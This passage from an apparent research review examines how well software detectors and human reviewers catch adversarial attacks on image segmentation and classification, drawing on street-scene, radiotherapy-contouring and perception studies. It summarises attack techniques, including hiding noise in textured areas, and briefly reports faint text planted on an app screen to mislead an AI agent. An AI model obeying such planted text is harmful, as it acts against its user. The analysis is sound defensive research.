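| Cautious | 2 | 98 | 30 | 98% | 64% |
| Sensitive | 20 | 100 | 80 | 90% | 80% |

Choosing the better threshold for each attack gives 98% and 80%, an average of 89%. An operator who does not know which attack to expect has to use one threshold for both, and the average falls to 81% or 85%, depending on the threshold.

The hit rate at a fixed false alarm rate is a fairer measure. Maag and colleagues measured it at 5% false alarms and called it a safety-critical measure, but they published the results only as a chart, without stating the values. We can roughly estimate the hit rate from the area under the curve if we assume that the suspicion scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width. Areas of 80, 90 and 99 then correspond to hit rates of about 32%, 57% and 95% at 5% false alarms. The range of 80 to 100 for class deletion may therefore include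 both a detector that misses two thirds of the attacks and one that misses almost none.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for live video. The Cityscapes camera records 17 frames a second, so there would be about 50 false alarms a minute, though many would come in clusters because neighbouring frames are alike.

### Maps that are even but wrong

The detectors had trouble telling clean images from those altered by one attack, even when it gave most pixels the wrong class. The attack takes many small steps, each of which increases the network's error without aiming for any particular false map. The resulting segmentation often has only a few classes, in large connected regions, and the network is confident about them. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* reports that the attack gave 81% of pixels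 the wrong class at ε = 16.

The heatmap of such an image is dark except along the borders between regions. Its average entropy is lower than normal, which can reveal the attack, but only if the detector flags unusually low entropy as well as unusually high entropy.

A person who compares the map with the photograph should reject it at once, because the map shows a busy junction as a few large blobs. Nobody has tested this with viewers, but the blobs should be much easier to notice than a slightly ragged wall.

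Software can also catch an attack that a person would miss. Suppose an attack turns three pedestrians into pavement and the network is only 60% sure of the new label. A reviewer who sees only the segmentation map finds an even stretch of pavement, while the heatmap has three bright patches with an entropy of about 0.23. Because people and software can miss different attacks, using both should catch more than using either alone. This works only if the reviewer also sees some of the images that the software has passed. Otherwise, she may never see the map of confident blobs.

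Detectors had mixed results against attacks that make the network output a segmentation of a different street. On DeepLabv3+, Maag and colleagues found that two methods reproduced the false street well but left predictions uncertain in some areas, so the detectors worked well. Two other methods produced confident predictions across large parts of the false street and were harder to detect. Comparing the segmentation map with the photograph would reveal all four attacks.

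### Comparing overlapping crops

Another way to test a segmentation is to run the network again on parts of the image. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut two overlapping squares from the image, segment each separately, and compare the results where the squares overlap.

The squares measure 512 by 512 pixels, and the second is shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so they share between 77% and 88% of their area. The program computes the IoU for each class in the shared area and averages over the classes. It repeats this for up to 50 random pairs and flags the image if the average agreement is lower than normal for clean images.

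The test works because a network uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it. On a clean photograph, a slightly different crop rarely changes a pixel's class, except near the edges of objects. But an attacker has usually computed the perturbation for the whole image. Cropping removes some of the surroundings the perturbation depends on, so the network starts to lose parts of the false map, and the lost parts differ from square to square.

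With five or more pairs of crops, the area under the curve was close to 100, even when the attacker knew about the test and optimised the perturbation for random crops as well as for the whole image. Xiao and colleagues think there are too many possible crops for an attacker to optimise for them all. A simpler test, which blurred the image and checked whether the segmentation changed, did about as well until the attacker prepared for it. Its area under the curve then dropped to 0 in some cases, meaning that every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one.

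Most of the false maps in these experiments were absurd, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a single plain colour, and a reviewer could reject them without software. The most realistic target was a driving scene without cars, but it still replaced the whole map. Removing only the pedestrians could be harder to detect, because the segmentations of the crops would still match almost everywhere else. If ten classes appear in the shared area and the segmentations don't match at all for one of them, the average agreement drops by no more than 0.1.

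The test also takes much more computation than the entropy method, which uses the probabilities from the original run. Fifty pairs require 100 additional runs of the network for each image, or 1,700 a second at the Cityscapes camera's frame rate. The inconsistency appears only when the network runs again, so a person looking at the original map cannot see it.

### Attacks that aim for a tidy map

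All these methods work best when the attacker has been careless or has had to compromise, for example by using a single pattern for every photograph, which made the results of the pedestrian attack ragged. But an attacker can also aim for a plausible segmentation. Chen and colleagues used their perturbation network to remove pedestrians, to insert them, and to do both together, deleting people in one place and adding them in another. On Cityscapes, about 68% of the targeted pixels took the intended class and 89% of the others kept theirs. The result still contained remnants of the original people. If the method improved, a hurried reviewer who only checked that both pictures contained people would find nothing wrong.

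Tidier attacks mainly make a tidy map less reassuring to a reviewer. If 80% of attacked maps look ragged but only 5% of clean ones do, a tidy map is fairly reassuring, because only 20% of attacked maps are tidy, compared with 95% of clean ones. If attackers improve until only 10% of their maps are ragged, 90% of attacked maps are tidy, and a tidy map is hardly reassuring at all, though a ragged one is still a reason to look more closely.

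A defender can instead look for disagreement between two networks, a method that does not depend on the segmentation being ragged. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object separately. They counted two findings as a match if the labels were the same and the locations overlapped by a set amount, for example an IoU of 50%. They then calculated the share of each network's findings that had a match in the other's, and used the harmonic mean of the two shares as the consistency score.

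For example, if one network finds ten objects in a clean image, the other finds eight, and six match, the shares are 60% and 75% and the score is 0.67. If an attack makes the first network report 30 objects, of which five match the second network's eight, the score drops to 0.26. According to the paper, a threshold as high as 0.75 would cause false alarms, as it would for the clean image here, and one as low as 0.2 would miss attacks, including this one.

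The researchers attacked 1,000 driving images from BDD100K at ε = 16. All 30 pairs of networks achieved an area under the curve above 85, and the best reached 99.9. The attacker optimised each perturbation for only one network of the pair. It often harmed the other too, especially if both used the same kind of feature extractor, but when it did, the two networks tended to make different mistakes.

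An attacker who knows about both networks could try to make their outputs agree on a false scene. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) therefore consider detection methods useful in practice but not "hard defenses".

### How robust current networks are

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that newer networks have improved much more on ordinary photographs than under attack, so detection still matters. Transformers coped better with blur, fog and random noise, but they were still vulnerable to the strong attacks that defeated almost every model.

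Transformers do have an advantage against weaker attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested a single-step attack and found that SegFormer, a transformer, withstood it better than DeepLabv3+. The accuracy of a SegFormer model trained on images with altered textures fell to about 80% of its normal level, then barely changed as the perturbation grew stronger. Attacks that take hundreds of steps are much harder to withstand.

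In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a 300-step attack that concentrated on pixels the network still classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of pixels classified correctly before and after the attack. ADE20K is a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Network and photographs | Adversarial training | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
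| PSPNet, Cityscapes | no | 95.3 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | yes | 94.9 | 4.1 | – | – | – |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | yes | 92.7 | – | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | yes | 70.5 | – | 55.8 | 27.5 | 3.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | yes | 69.1 | – | 55.4 | 34.0 | 9.1 |

Changing pixel values by 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, made the standard street-scene network wrong about practically every pixel. A reviewer has little chance of seeing such a change in the photograph, but anyone who compared the segmentation map with the photograph should notice the errors.

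The best adversarially trained networks force the attacker to use a stronger perturbation, but their scores can overstate their robustness. About 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC test images are background, so a map that labelled every pixel as background would score about as well as UPerNet does at ε = 8. When Halmosi and colleagues tested a similar network at that strength and left out the background, its accuracy was 53%.

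The evaluation ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. Networks trained on equal numbers of clean and altered images got almost every pixel wrong. Those trained only on altered images resisted better, but their accuracy on clean Cityscapes images fell from 93% to about 84%.

The networks most robust to attack preserved large objects but lost small ones. In one pair of examples, a large bird remained mostly intact while small birds vanished from the map. The usual score obscures this loss because it pools the pixels of all images, which gives large objects most of the weight. For the network with 53% accuracy, the score under attack was 33% when pooled but only 13% when every image counted equally.

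Most pedestrians in a street scene are small objects. Halmosi and colleagues showed the effect on Pascal VOC rather than on street scenes, but if it carries over, adversarial training could make a successful attack harder to notice. The road and buildings would stay intact while the people disappeared, even if the attacker was only trying to cause as many errors as possible.

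## Clinicians checking automatically drawn organ outlines

Metzen and colleagues guessed that a ragged segmentation would make people suspicious, but nobody has tested this on street scenes. The nearest evidence comes from radiotherapy, where hospital staff inspect segmentations every working day. Software outlines the tumour and the organs around it on a patient's scan, a clinician corrects or approves the outlines, and a planning program uses them to aim the radiation. If an outline is wrong, part of the tumour may get too little radiation or a healthy organ too much.

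Some of the errors in these studies were ordinary software mistakes, and researchers planted the others, but none were adversarial. No published study appears to have measured how many adversarial segmentations people catch.

### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

A scan is a stack of cross-sections, called slices, usually a few millimetres apart. The software outlines each organ on every slice where it finds the organ, and the clinician scrolls through the stack. The outline lies on top of the scan, so the clinician can check it by comparing the two.

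According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the English health-technology body NICE approved nine suppliers of auto-contouring software in 2023 on condition that a health professional reviews the outlines before use. Whoever approves an outline is responsible for it. The guidance describes reviewing as a different skill from drawing and recommends that hospitals set aside time for it.

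Reviewers have a few minutes for each patient. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) had four oncologists check and edit outlines of the prostate and rectum, which typically took between 4.5 and 7 minutes per patient. Later reviews of the whole treatment plan, often held in a meeting of colleagues, are quicker. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* reports an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan, or 7 if the case needs discussion.

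Software may remove the most suspicious features of an outline before a clinician sees it. *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial program that smooths its outlines, removes outliers and fills in between slices. Another program, presented at the 2026 congress of ESTRO, the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology, flags organs outlined in several disconnected pieces. Software can easily find stray islands and jagged edges, so the errors left for people are disproportionately smooth. Similar processing might also smooth a ragged adversarial segmentation, though none of these studies tested this.

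### Gross outliers, missing slices and smooth mistakes

In *Know your model*, an abstract in the ESTRO congress book (2026), Nicholson, Rangaswamy and colleagues compared how well people recognise two kinds of error. Their hospital network in Dublin had used outlining software for three years. They audited 4,291 organ outlines from before and after its introduction for random gross outliers, which changed the radiation dose by more than 10 gray, and for systematic errors, such as an organ the software consistently drew too large. For scale, the prostate patients in the study by Rogowski and colleagues were prescribed 42.7 gray over the whole treatment.

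Ten regular users then each sorted ten unedited outlines into four categories: random error, systematic error, minor changes only, or software correct but hospital practice needing change. They identified 65% of the gross outliers and 50% of the systematic errors. Their false alarm rate for systematic errors was 21%, lower than their detection rate, so they could recognise these errors to some extent. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that users were still somewhat vigilant about random errors but had become complacent about systematic ones.

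This is only weak evidence that odd-looking errors are easier to catch. There were about 100 ratings, and if a quarter of them concerned each category, the gap between 65% and 50% would be about four ratings. The outliers were also defined by their effect on the dose, not by their appearance, so some may have been smooth. A user who saw that an outline was wrong but chose the wrong category was counted as having missed the error.

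Training seems to have mattered more than the kind of error. The hospital network had warned staff about systematic errors in spinal cord outlines, and users recognised 83% of them. Users had received no such training for the parotid, a salivary gland, and recognised 17% of the systematic errors there.

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted clearly irregular errors in the outlines of targets, the regions that the radiation should cover. They deleted ten slices from one outline and removed one whole side of another. Four medical physicists, who thought they were testing how easy the system was to use, had to upload the outlines, match each outline's name to one in the system, look through the outlines and approve them.

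The first physicist reviewed ten patients and caught one of the two errors. The researchers then fixed a software bug that had hidden the deletions from the system's list of edits. They also dropped the one-sided target, because the physicist said judging targets was a doctor's job. The remaining physicists each reviewed five patients, and none noticed the missing slices, which were the only error left to find.

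The physicists gave several reasons. They saw the approval as a formality, they were uncomfortable questioning a doctor's outlines, and they had to read a long PDF instead of using their normal planning software. The PDF showed one slice at a time, which probably made the gap harder to see, because a slice with no target outline looks odd only next to its neighbours.

Reviewers did better in other parts of the test. Residents comparing prescriptions with a summary form caught 75% of planted errors at first. After the researchers rearranged the form, a new group caught all of them. Four of five radiation therapists caught every error in a set of scans. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. An operator who counts only rejected items would record those errors as missed.

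An earlier study by the same group, *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), included a smooth outline in the wrong place. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which had a planted error. They caught 68% of the errors in their normal review and 88% two weeks later, when they used a checklist on new plans. Among 14 residents, those without a checklist caught 53% and those with one caught 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The error residents found hardest was a target that did not match the prescribed region. The researchers suggested that targets based on lymph node regions are difficult to judge by eye.

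| Error | Reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random gross outliers | 10 regular users | 65% |
| Systematic errors | 10 regular users | 50% |
| Ten slices missing from a target | physicists after the first | 0% |
| Target does not match prescription, no checklist | 8 physicists | 50% |
| Target does not match prescription, no checklist | 8 residents | 0% |
| Target does not match prescription, with checklist | 8 physicists | 100% |
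| Target does not match prescription, with checklist | 6 residents | 17% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to determine which kind of error is easier to catch. They do show that an irregular outline doesn't always arouse suspicion, and that experienced reviewers can find a smooth error when prompted to check for it. Neither study by Nealon and colleagues gives a false alarm rate, so some of the improvement with the checklist could come from reviewers being more willing to report problems.

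### Planted errors in a busy meeting

In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln, Kelly and their colleagues tested error detection at the weekly meetings where radiation oncologists review one another's treatment plans. They randomly inserted plans with simulated errors among the real ones. The doctors caught 55% of the inserted plans that had clinically significant problems.

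The meetings covered about 48 cases an hour, or 75 seconds each, according to *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, an editorial by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020). Doctors caught 75% of the errors in the first half hour and 25% in the last. Some people left early, which would lower the second figure even if those who stayed remained as alert.

The detection rate also rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of the senior doctors found out about the study. Since the task stayed the same, this may be the best evidence here of how much vigilance can help. The 55% rate is therefore probably too high for doctors who don't suspect a test. However, most of the errors were in palliative cases, which the researchers chose for safety, and doctors may review those less strictly.

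The planted errors concerned treatment plans in general, so the study can't show whether reviewers would have noticed a ragged outline. Talcott and colleagues suggested holding shorter meetings and planting errors regularly. Chera and colleagues wanted the review to happen before planning starts, when there is less pressure to leave things as they are.

### Corrections that stop short

A reviewer can notice that an outline is wrong and still leave much of the error uncorrected. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Another is anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see.

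In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) examined this question in the treatment of bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape between scans, so software has to adapt the target outline to each new scan. The researchers looked for short stretches of outline where two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines from both programs and from a third method that copied the old outline. They were not told which method had produced each outline. They could see the earlier scan and its reference outline beside the new scan, and had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

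In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position was also further from it after physicians made their corrections. On average, 70% of the original error remained, so a stretch that was 10 mm out would still be about 7 mm out after correction. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the worst corrected practically nothing. Physicians with more than two years of experience did somewhat better.

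The physicians usually made larger changes to the worse outlines, so they had not overlooked them, but they stopped correcting too early. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because the border of a target is partly a matter of judgement and the software might be right. But combining the corrections of all thirteen physicians into a consensus outline still left 62% of the error. Extra reviewers help little if they all start from the same wrong outline and err in the same direction.

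Agreement between reviewers can therefore be misleading. In the study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two oncologists agreed much more closely on the prostate when they edited the software's outlines than when they drew their own. Their average overlap rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical outlines. But the edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no closer to an expert panel's consensus than the hand-drawn ones.

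People also seem to edit less as they get used to a system. In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues followed more than 400 patients at a hospital in Cyprus. Staff changed 13 of 14 structures less in routine use than when the hospital first evaluated the software. After the researchers presented these findings, one radiographer began to edit far more.

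It is unclear whether editing made the outlines better. In another ESTRO abstract, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues had five radiation therapists judge one another's edited outlines without knowing whose they were. The therapist who edited the parotid least got the lowest marks for it, but another who edited the mouth most heavily also scored poorly there. A manager can use the amount of editing to see that reviewers are behaving differently, but not to determine which of them is right.

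Showing reviewers where the software's outline is uncertain, like the entropy heatmap in the previous section, might direct their attention better. Rogowski and colleagues gave four oncologists a coloured map of where ten versions of the model disagreed. With the map, the oncologists made 50% fewer edits where uncertainty was lowest, and three of them worked faster. This saves time if the model is right, but if an attack has caused an error in an area marked as low uncertainty, the map will steer the reviewer away from it.

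The 50% may overstate the map's influence, because the oncologists always saw the map in the second round. A study of rectal cancer outlines, also from ESTRO, varied the order. Six clinicians edited outlines that other clinicians had drawn, believing they came from a model. The map made no difference to how much they edited, but they edited much less in the second round than in the first, with or without the map.

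A breast-screening experiment shows how strong automation bias can be, although it concerned labels rather than outlines. Dratsch and colleagues, as summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

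A missing finding can have a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the software failed to mark cancers. Readers' median hit rate dropped from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a pedestrian missing from a segmented street scene, because the evidence was in the image but the missing mark drew attention away from it.

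### From organs to street scenes

Street scenes are in some ways easier to check than organ outlines. Anyone can recognise a pedestrian in a clear photograph, whereas a clinician has to judge whether a blurred border is a few millimetres out. An adversarial segmentation of a street may also be ragged across the whole image rather than along one organ.

In other respects, clinicians have an easier job than someone checking live video of a street. They know which organs to expect, so a missing bladder is obvious, whereas the person watching the street doesn't know how many pedestrians there should be. Clinicians also have minutes to check a still image, and they expect to make corrections. People who miss half the errors under those conditions are unlikely to do much better on live video, unless the errors are far more obvious.

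Familiarity could also make raggedness a less useful clue. The universal perturbation from 2017 damages the background in every frame. A reviewer who sees such output all day might come to think it normal for the system, much as the staff in Dublin seem to have become used to systematic errors. This is speculation, but it could be tested by comparing reviewers who first see clean maps with those who see damaged ones from the start.

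When errors are rare, reviewers may also flag far more clean outlines than faulty ones. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm*, found so few gross failures in head and neck outlines that they thought hospitals might soon no longer need to inspect every outline. Suppose 10 in 10,000 maps are altered, and reviewers perform as the Dublin users did on systematic errors, with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 21%. They would catch five altered maps and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean ones. A clinician can recheck a flagged outline in a few minutes, but a vehicle operator can't stop the car that often.

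The Royal College of Radiologists mentions deliberately introducing errors as a way to assess bias, a method hospitals already have. Researchers could use it with street scenes to replace these estimates with measurements. They could mix ragged and clean adversarial maps with unaltered ones, without telling reviewers how many to expect, and count both hits and false alarms.

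## Pixel noise, and how strong it must be before people see it

The clinicians in the last section inspected the software's output, but a reviewer can also look for an attack in the photograph itself, where the noise that misleads the network may show up as grain. Metzen and colleagues expected people to see the noise in their street-scene attack (ε = 10) only on closer inspection. They did not test this, but other researchers have shown altered pictures to several hundred people. How strong the noise must be before people see it depends on the kind of noise, the picture, and probably whether viewers know to look for something.

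### Raising a change until it shows

Sen and colleagues measured the just noticeable difference in three photographs that often appear in research on adversarial examples: a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They made ten kinds of change to each photograph. Two were adversarial noise patterns computed against Inception V3, a widely used image classifier. The other eight were simpler changes, such as altering a single red value, a small box in the middle, or every pixel.

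Participants pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change by a step and another to weaken it. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. The researchers did not tell them what kind of change to expect or how many steps they had taken. To identify people who were clicking without looking, the researchers added four trials in which the picture did not change until step 20, when heavy noise appeared. They kept only the participants who stopped within two steps of that point in all four trials, which left 42 of the 68 people enrolled.

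The thresholds therefore come from careful viewers under good conditions. Participants had the original at hand, and each key press changed the picture in place, which probably drew their attention to the difference. An inspector who sees a picture once, without the original, would probably miss some noise that these participants caught.

Participants noticed the adversarial noise on the panda at a strength of 4, but noticed the 8-by-12-pixel box on the cat only at 35. Inception V3 began to classify the cat as a lynx at a strength of 20, so between 20 and 35 the box changed the classification without the average viewer noticing it. Mistaking a cat for a lynx is a fairly mild error, but the researchers had not tuned the box to mislead the classifier. An attacker who tuned it could presumably cause a worse error with a box of the same size.

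### How badly the usual measures fit human vision

A distance measure reduces the difference between two pictures to one number. Researchers usually set a limit on that number and assume that people cannot see changes below it. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used ε or a similar pixel measure. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the measure matched human perception.

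If a measure did match perception, people would begin to notice every kind of change at the same distance. Sen and colleagues turned this into a ratio:

κ = largest distance at which people begin to notice a change / smallest such distance

A perfect measure would have a κ of 1. If the measure were the largest change to any pixel value, and people noticed grain at 4 but a small box only at 56, κ would be 56/4, or 14.

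Some participants never noticed certain changes. About half, for example, failed to see a single altered red value even at the maximum strength of 128. The researchers therefore calculated κ in two ways, once from the median threshold of the participants who noticed the change and once from the strength at which a quarter of all participants had noticed it. The table gives the range across the three photographs.

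| Distance measure | κ, median of those who noticed | κ, first quarter to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (ε) | 14–14.3 | 17–24 |
| 3-norm (cube root of the summed cubes) | 11–18 | 6–20 |
| Euclidean distance (2-norm) | 90–143 | 46–163 |
| Distance between Inception V3's internal features | 355–854 | 297–704 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 12,000–57,000 | 16,000–256,000 |
| Earth mover's distance | 43,000–68,000 | 23,000–80,000 |
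| Sum of all changes (1-norm) | 46,000–500,000 | 24,000–84,000 |

None of the measures had a ratio close to 1. The true ratios could be even higher, because the ten kinds of change are unlikely to include the most and least visible ones.

The single-pixel changes partly explain the very large ratios. Changing all 268,203 colour values in a picture by 10 steps gives a total change of about 2.7 million, while changing one value by 50 gives a total of only 50. Any measure that adds up or averages changes over the whole picture will do badly when the test includes both. It might still be useful for comparing two kinds of noise that each cover the whole picture.

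Even there, though, the simple measures did not reliably match what people noticed. On the macaw, the median participant noticed one of the adversarial patterns at a Euclidean distance of 1,049, but noticed a change of the same size in every colour value only at 4,402. Those distances correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 steps per colour value. People were therefore about four times as sensitive to the adversarial pattern as to the even change.

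### Warned viewers and photographs of birds

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, by Redgrave and Czajka, includes a survey that is closer to an inspector's task. Its 330 participants judged single 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds without the original beside them. The researchers first showed them two pairs of clean and altered pictures, one with noise at ε = 8 and the other with noise at ε = 1 to show how faint it could be.

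Participants almost always missed the noise at ε = 1. They correctly flagged most pictures at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8.

Redgrave and Czajka plot the false alarm rate but do not give the number in their discussion. It was probably low, because people rarely flagged pictures with noise at ε = 1 and are unlikely to have flagged clean ones much more often. A general tendency to answer "perturbed" therefore can't explain much of the 80%.

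The survey was still easier than real inspection. Participants knew about the noise and had seen examples of it. Four in five pictures were altered, and each bird appeared at every noise strength, so an attentive participant could compare the versions from memory. A reviewer who sees thousands of clean pictures for every altered one has none of these advantages and would probably miss more altered pictures.

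Redgrave and Czajka conclude that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most model failures at ε = 8. Another experiment with warned participants, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, casts doubt on this. At ε = 8, people flagged only 27% of the altered pictures, along with about 7% of the clean ones. At ε = 16, the false alarm rate was only 2%, but people missed more than half of the altered pictures. Fewer of the pictures in this test were altered, which may have made people more reluctant to flag them, and the noise was of a different kind.

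The type of noise matters. In the same paper's ranking test, all four attacks used ε = 16. People picked AnyAttack most often, although it changed pixel values by about 14 steps on average, slightly less than the 15 steps of the runner-up, SSA-CWA. The other two attacks averaged about 8 and 10 steps, and people picked them about equally often.

### What the classifier loses before people notice

Redgrave and Czajka also tested how well bird classifiers withstood noise at the four strengths they had shown to people. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ResNet50, a common convolutional network, labelled correctly when choosing among 200 species.

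| Noise | No protection | Standard adversarial training | Friendly adversarial training | How well people spotted the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.7 | 34.6 | 53.2 | – |
| ε = 1 | 0.15 | 27.8 | 44.0 | hardly ever |
| ε = 2 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 35.3 | poorly |
| ε = 4 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | more than half the time |
| ε = 8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 | over 80% of the time |

The unprotected classifier was already wrong about practically every bird at ε = 1. Random guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time. An attacker has no reason to use visible noise against such a network, so asking people to look for grain adds almost no protection.

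Robust training could change that. If a classifier kept its accuracy at ε = 1 and ε = 2, an attacker would have to use ε = 4 or more, where warned viewers begin to do well. Training a classifier to resist the weaker attacks, and relying on human inspection for the stronger ones, is more realistic than training it to resist attacks of every strength.

The networks in this test did not achieve it. Friendly adversarial training, which uses altered images that only just fool the network, gave the best ResNet50 result at ε = 2. But the network trained this way still misclassified about a sixth of the birds it had identified correctly on clean pictures when noise was added at ε = 1, and a third at ε = 2. It also got 47% of clean pictures wrong, compared with 26% for the unprotected network.

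Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves the most informative parts of each training image unaltered, so the network can still learn their fine details. The version that chose those parts automatically raised accuracy on clean pictures to 57.2%, and at ε = 1 it matched friendly training at 44%. At ε = 8 its accuracy was only 1.6%, but people are best able to notice noise that strong. This may be a sensible trade-off if a person actually checks the pictures.

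Results are more hopeful on simpler tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, a larger network with standard adversarial training labelled 84% of pictures correctly when they were clean and 76% at ε = 2. But these pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the survey did not test how easily people see noise in them.

### Even areas and busy ones

Forcing an attacker to use stronger noise helps a reviewer only if the noise is where she can see it. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) observed that adversarial noise forms visible patterns in even areas such as a clear sky, but is hard to see among leaves or in a crowd. They also noted that people soon learn to recognise the patterns typical of a particular network after seeing a number of examples. Some training would therefore probably help reviewers, at least against attackers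 who do not try to hide the noise.

An attacker can exploit this difference between areas. Göpfert and colleagues calculated the entropy of the grey values in each pixel's neighbourhood, the same measure that Maag and colleagues applied to class probabilities. It is high where many different grey values occur.

The attack then alters only pixels where the entropy is above a threshold. This works because a classifier often responds to a feature wherever it appears in the image, so the attacker can place the misleading features in a textured area, such as a hedge, and leave smooth areas, such as the sky, unchanged.

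To test whether this hid the noise, the researchers took 80 photographs and made two altered versions of each, one with noise all over and one with noise only in the busy areas. Inception V3 gave both versions a wrong label with at least 99% confidence. Each of 35 participants saw every original separately paired with a copy of itself and with each of its two altered versions. They had five seconds to look at each pair and then decided whether the two pictures were identical.

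Participants almost always recognised identical pairs. They mistook pairs with ordinary noise for identical less than half of the time, and pairs with hidden noise more than half of the time. Göpfert and colleagues overstate this result when they write that people did not perceive the hidden noise as a difference. Participants called these pairs identical less often than the truly identical ones, so they must have noticed some of the noise. The paper also mentions faint traces around strong edges.

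The experiment can't provide a visibility threshold in terms of ε, because the attack ran until the classifier was certain enough, without a small limit on the change to each pixel. Confining noise to a smaller area usually takes more steps, so the hidden noise may have been stronger where it appeared. This is a problem for the plan to push attackers towards visible strengths, because an attacker who needs stronger noise can put it where people are least likely to see it.

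*IAP* (2025) applied a similar idea to patches, which confine the change to one area of the picture. It optimised the position and pattern of the patch to make it hard to see. The 28 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, picked out the altered picture in a pair 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch attack.

The sky and the road are good places to look first for noise in a street scene. But Fischer and colleagues could confine much of their attack to the pedestrians, so a clean sky and road are only weak evidence that an image is unaltered. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues noticed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the same small change can look larger in dark parts of a picture, so people may see noise in a night scene that they would miss in a daytime one.

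### Is noise at ε = 10 visible only on closer inspection?

Most participants in the bird survey, who were looking closely, saw noise slightly weaker than ε = 10. This supports Metzen and colleagues' claim that people can see such noise when they look closely. There is much less evidence for their other claim, that people miss it if they aren't looking for it.

The closest experiment, reported in *When Agents See Differently* (2026), used faint text rather than pixel noise. Researchers added the text to the top of a phone app's screen to mislead an AI agent that operates the app, then showed screenshots to 186 people without mentioning the text. Nobody noticed it, although about 11% reported something else, such as a missing back button. When told where to look, 37% still could not see it. Nine other people used the app on their own phones, and none of them noticed the text either.

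The result shows that unwarned people can report problems and still overlook the attack. But over a third of participants couldn't see the text even at six times magnification, so it was probably fainter than noise at ε = 10. The result therefore doesn't show that people would overlook the noise in the street scenes.

The street scenes also differ from the bird pictures in ways that could raise or lower the threshold. They are 1024 by 512 pixels, between four and five times as wide as the bird pictures, so if both are displayed at the same width, the noise in the street scenes has a finer grain and is harder to see. But street scenes often have large areas of sky and road, where noise is most visible.

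The pattern of a universal perturbation might be much easier to notice on video than in a single photograph, because it would stay still while the street moved past, like dirt on a windscreen. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Other studies also disagree about strengths near 10. The side-by-side face test in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* found an average success rate of 61% at ε = 8, but results varied a good deal. Some people may have seen the noise fairly well while others were mostly guessing.

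Two studies of voting machines relied on less formal judgements. For *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), the researchers themselves examined altered images of ballot marks and judged the noise imperceptible up to ε = 8 and noticeable from ε = 16. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at printed examples and decided by majority vote that noise at ε = 16 was imperceptible. The experts may have accepted a higher value because printing hides some of the noise. Neither study measured how often people mistake clean ballots for altered ones.

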